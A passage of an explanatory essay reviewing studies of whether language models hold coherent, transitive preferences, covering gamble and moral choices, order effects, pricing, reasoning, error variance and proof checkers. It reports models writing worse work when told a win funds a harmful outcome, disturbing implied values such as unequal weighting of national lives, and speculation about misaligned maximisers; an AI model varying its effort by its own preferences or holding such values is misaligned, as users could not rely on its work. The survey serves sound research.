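Transitivity and the laws of probability are coherence norms. Stability is almost one, since two answers to the same question should agree. Random error is different because measuring it usually requires knowing the right answer. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a headline about "coherent" or "incoherent" AI means little unless the reader knows which test the researchers used.

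### Stated preferences

In these studies, a model "prefers" an outcome if it picks that outcome when asked, whatever is going on inside it. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, collected 60,000 choices between pairs of gambles from ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. They found substantial evidence of intransitive choices only 11 times, always in versions tuned for conversation or following instructions.

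Gambles are easy to compare, because each comes with a prize and a probability. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried a much more varied set of 500 outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, putting each pair in both orders. They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), choosing the numbers that best fitted this formula:

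P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)).

Φ uses the bell curve to turn the gap between the averages into a probability. If x is one unit better on average and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

More capable models fitted the formula better. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, whereas choosing at random between the options in each pair would produce cycles in 25%. The value larger models gave a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as expected-utility theory requires. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow. But coherence doesn't guarantee decent values in machines any more than in people, and some of these values are disturbing. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that it would give up roughly ten American lives to save one Japanese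 life.

The fit depends on averaging, however. A model that always picked whichever option came first would look indifferent between every pair, since each outcome would win half the time. Averaging can even turn two cycles into a ranking, as in this made-up example, where a model says which of two acts is morally worse:

| Judgment | Original order | Options swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
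| x is worse than y | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| y is worse than z | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| z is worse than x | 60% | 20% | 40% |

In the original order, the model usually judges x worse than y, y worse than z, and z worse than x. Swapping the options reverses this cycle. Averaging the results from both orders ranks x worst, then y, then z, with no cycle.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models to compare violations of moral principles such as fairness, loyalty and sanctity. Each model made 12 sets of choices, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders. Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a single ranking, but the model followed its ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only eight. Swapping the options changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to fit one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. When Wasson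 and colleagues averaged each model's choices, four of the five models had tidy and very similar rankings, but these matched none of the separate sets.

Ranking the principles differently for mild and severe violations may be sensible, but no moral reason can depend on which option comes first. Wasson and colleagues had the models answer at once, without first writing out their reasoning. Reasoning first might have made their answers more stable. The study's result doesn't prove that the rankings Mazeika and colleagues found are artefacts. But a person who asks for advice gets one answer, not an average, so the stability of single answers matters more to her.

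### Better versions of the same thing

A utility function can fit one list of choices and fail on slightly different ones. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tests this by using better and worse versions of outcomes from the earlier study. Suppose a model prefers a drug that eases a disease over a new park, and a drug that cures the disease over one that only eases it. It should then choose the cure over the park. If it chooses the park, its preferences are circular.

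Ajayi and colleagues made 100 such ladders of seven versions each, keeping only those whose order another model confirmed. They compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A ladder passed the comparison with an outcome if a better version was never less likely to win than a worse one.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
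| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

A single small drop anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure, but an outcome that loses every comparison passes because its chance of winning never falls. Reasoning helped all three models, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. Tak and colleagues also found that models followed the axioms of rational choice more often when they reasoned first.

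The middle-sized model did best, which counts against the idea that coherence simply grows with size. But three models from one family are weak evidence against a trend across 23 models. The three also differ in training, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the methods companies use to make small models may make them more consistent.

### One ranking or several

If a model's choices conflict, it may have one ranking and apply it with errors, or several rankings and switch between them. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tried to distinguish these explanations. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, people in a driving dilemma, the populations of American cities, and the half-lives of isotopes. In the driving dilemma, one model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive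 rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues test a stronger condition than transitivity. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this condition more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same. The researchers conclude that no single ranking with random noise can explain the choices. A mixture of several rankings often predicted new choices better. They compare a model to a parliament because its training text comes from millions of people with conflicting values.

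Their conclusion holds only if the noise is the same for every option. Suppose B is always worth 1 and C always 0, while A is worth 2 on average with a spread of 10. B then always beats C, but A beats B only 54% of the time and C 58%. The condition requires A always to beat C, so these choices violate it, even though they come from one ranking with A at the top. Mazeika and colleagues' formula allows such cases because it gives each outcome its own spread. The test does rule out the simplest kind of noisy ranking.

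The moral study gives the parliament less support. Only 13 of its 60 sets fitted a mixture of consistent rankings, while 36 fitted one ranking. Both studies can be right because Wasson and colleagues asked whether a mixture fits the choices exactly, while Chawla and colleagues asked which model predicts better and allowed for some random answers. Neither study supports inferring one stable set of values from a model's averages.

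The city comparisons show that inconsistency can come from factual mistakes as well as from values. A model whose answers there form a cycle has got a fact wrong, and more knowledge about cities would remove the cycle, as it did for the person using the 1991 version of take-the-best.

### Prices and investments

People often choose one bet but put a higher price on the other, and language models are similarly inconsistent about prices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of what a customer wanted from a flight, flat or hotel, then asked for prices in two ways. Suppose a model says that the customer would pay at most $400 for one flight and $300 for another. These answers imply that, if both flights cost the same, the second would have to become $100 cheaper for the customer to be indifferent. But when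 asked directly for that discount, the model might say $40.

Ford and colleagues repeated each question to average out random variation, and still found large disagreements between the two methods. No single list of dollar values could reproduce the answers. The answers are a model's guesses about somebody else's preferences, so they don't show that the model's own preferences conflict. But the distinction hardly matters to a customer whose shopping agent works this way, because the agent could pick a different flight depending on how its programmer phrased the question.

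Models do much better when the prompt supplies the numbers. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between assets, each with a stated expected return and risk. The models' choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. But how strongly a model favoured an asset could depend on the asset's place in the menu, or on whether the menu included a third asset that was plainly worse than one of the others. These effects rarely changed which asset the model preferred unless two were almost equally attractive.

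The contrast makes sense because one simple formula can rank all the assets once each has a return and a risk. A similar formula may also explain why Llama's choices between gambles were so orderly. A model comparing a breach of loyalty with a breach of fairness is given no common scale, and a model pricing a flight has to produce the scale itself. If this explanation is right, it would be a mistake to infer from a model's skill with investments that it has a settled view about morals, or the reverse.

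### Preferences and effort

A model may rank outcomes consistently without acting on that ranking. Mazeika and colleagues found some connection between models' rankings and the choices they state. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This doesn't show that the models would act on their rankings, because they only said what they would choose.

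Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferences affect the quality of a model's work. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models in four areas, such as government policies and lives saved in different countries. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. Each model then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, supposedly for a competition. The prompt promised that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Three other models compared the texts without seeing the promises.

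| Comparison | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Explicit instruction to try hard against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote no better when promised an outcome they preferred than when promised one near the bottom of their own ranking. They could write better, and the judges could evidently recognise it, since an instruction to try hard improved the results in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. The models also responded to the promised outcomes, because harmful ones made the writing worse.

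This is strong evidence that promising a model an outcome it ranks highly doesn't improve its work, but weaker evidence that the model is incoherent. A good surgeon operates equally carefully whether or not she likes the cause her fee will go to, and nobody would call her preferences inconsistent. A model may also treat the promise as part of a writing exercise. Showing that a model's actions conflict with its stated preferences would require giving it a choice that really determined which outcome occurred. Zhou and Ackerman cite work that comes closer to this, in which Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

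The result means that the argument from waste cannot rely on questionnaire answers alone, because a utility function can predict a model's answers without the model acting to maximise it.

### Reworded questions and related forecasts

Stability is simpler to test on questions with right answers, because one can reword a question and see whether the model still gets it right. A model that is very accurate on a single try can do noticeably worse on this test. If it had a 3% chance of error on each version, independent of the others, it would get all five versions of a question right only about 86% of the time. Occasional errors can matter a great deal to someone who asks a system to do the same job a thousand times.

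Researchers can check a model's probabilities for consistency before anyone knows the right answer. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues (2024) measured how much a trader could earn from conflicts between a model's forecasts, as the bookmaker earned 20 cents from the woman with two rain tickets. Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, just as people who give coherent answers on a topic tend to know more about it.

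### Mistakes that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use "incoherence" in yet another way. They run one model on the same problem at least 30 times and split its error into bias, the part that stays the same, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. Their measure is

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

The score is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors cancel out on average scores 1. The score can rise while the model improves. If bias² falls from 4 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, the total error falls from 8 to 3, but the score rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

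Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Even on the same science question, runs that happened to be longer than usual had more variable errors than shorter ones, with about the same accuracy, so the pattern isn't only due to harder problems taking longer.

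The effect of model size depended on the difficulty of the question. In a family of Qwen models, random errors made up a smaller share of the larger models' errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks had both less systematic error (bias) and less random error (variance), but bias fell faster.

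This does not necessarily contradict the studies in which reasoning made models more coherent, because allowing a model more reasoning differs from observing that one run went on longer than another. The longer run may simply be one in which the model went off track. When Hägele and colleagues asked models for more reasoning, the share of random error fell slightly in every model but one.

The researchers infer that failures of advanced systems will more often resemble industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. That would be some comfort to people who fear a single-minded maximiser, but the tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could dominate as the other errors shrink. Random error is also fairly easy to reduce when a task can be repeated, because averaging the answers from several runs divides the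 variance by the number of runs. With a bias² of 1 and a variance of 2, four runs bring the variance down to 0.5 and its share of the total error from 67% to 33%. Averaging isn't possible for one-off actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

### What theorem-proving systems imply

AI systems have proved famous theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, but related systems change their moral rankings when the order of two options is swapped. One possible conclusion is that capability doesn't require coherence. Evolution and markets have produced many successful agents with conflicting preferences, and AI systems may be another example.

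The other possible conclusion is that capability requires coherence only within a task. A system that is proving a theorem has to use a symbol in the same sense on the first page and the fiftieth, and can't assume that a number is even in one step and odd in the next. The proof doesn't depend on whether the system would rather have a parrot or save a painting. If developers reward correct proofs, training will penalize contradictions in mathematics but not in preferences like that one.

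The second reading fits the measurements better. Models were most consistent about assets and gambles, where the options had comparable numbers, and least consistent about moral comparisons, where no result depended on the answer. The second reading also fits the modest version of the argument from waste, which predicts coherence only where incoherence would waste something. A defender of the first reading can reply that "within a task" is vague enough to cover every success and exclude every failure.

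Researchers could test whether capability needs coherence within a task by giving the same model many long projects, such as running a simulated shop for a year, and recording how often its decisions about prices and stock conflict. If coherence is needed, runs with fewer conflicts should earn more, even among runs with equally good information. If it isn't, conflicts should be unrelated to profit. The moral and preference studies can't answer this question because they don't give models a project at which they could succeed or fail. Many of them also tested small models or switched reasoning off, so the systems that failed their tests are mostly not the ones that prove famous theorems.

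The second reading is less reassuring as tasks grow longer. A system that answers single questions can contradict itself between answers with little effect on its performance. But managing a company's budget, staff and suppliers for years is a single task in which thousands of choices have to fit together, so training a system on its results would push it towards much broader coherence. Longer tasks also give random errors more chances to accumulate, and it's unclear which effect will be stronger.

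### Proof checkers

A system can also produce consistent work without being consistent itself, if something else catches its contradictions. Mathematicians use programs called proof checkers, such as Lean, to do this. Someone writes the theorem in an unambiguous formal language. The AI system writes a proof in the same language, and the program checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If a step fails, the checker reports an error and the system tries again.

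The system's own reasoning can then be quite disorderly. Suppose only one attempt in 100 produces a correct proof. Without a checker, a mathematician who took the first attempt would almost certainly have a wrong proof. With a checker to discard the incorrect ones, the system can make 500 independent attempts and have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one correct proof. The auction rules that made random traders efficient worked similarly, but a checker is much stricter because it rejects every invalid step, while a market only makes bad trades less likely.

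This weakens the claim that a capable system has to become coherent throughout. Where attempts are easy to check, developers may do better to build a checker than to remove every contradiction from the model. The model still needs to produce a correct attempt now and then, because a checker can't help if every attempt is wrong.

A checker also accepts any assumptions it is given. If someone defines n as a number that is both even and odd, a system can prove anything about n, and every step will pass. The checker can't determine whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, or whether the theorem is worth proving, so people or the AI system have to decide.

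Outside mathematics, checking for coherence leaves more undecided. A program could easily find the circle in Mr S.'s preferences, but it could not determine which of the three he should give up, and each choice would leave him with a different ranking. Developers can make that kind of decision for a model. Buchanan and Foster trained one to show whatever tolerance for risk they specified, and its choices closely matched their targets. Mazeika and colleagues moved a model's political preferences towards those of a simulated assembly of citizens. In both cases the researchers chose the target and could have used the same methods to pursue a different one.
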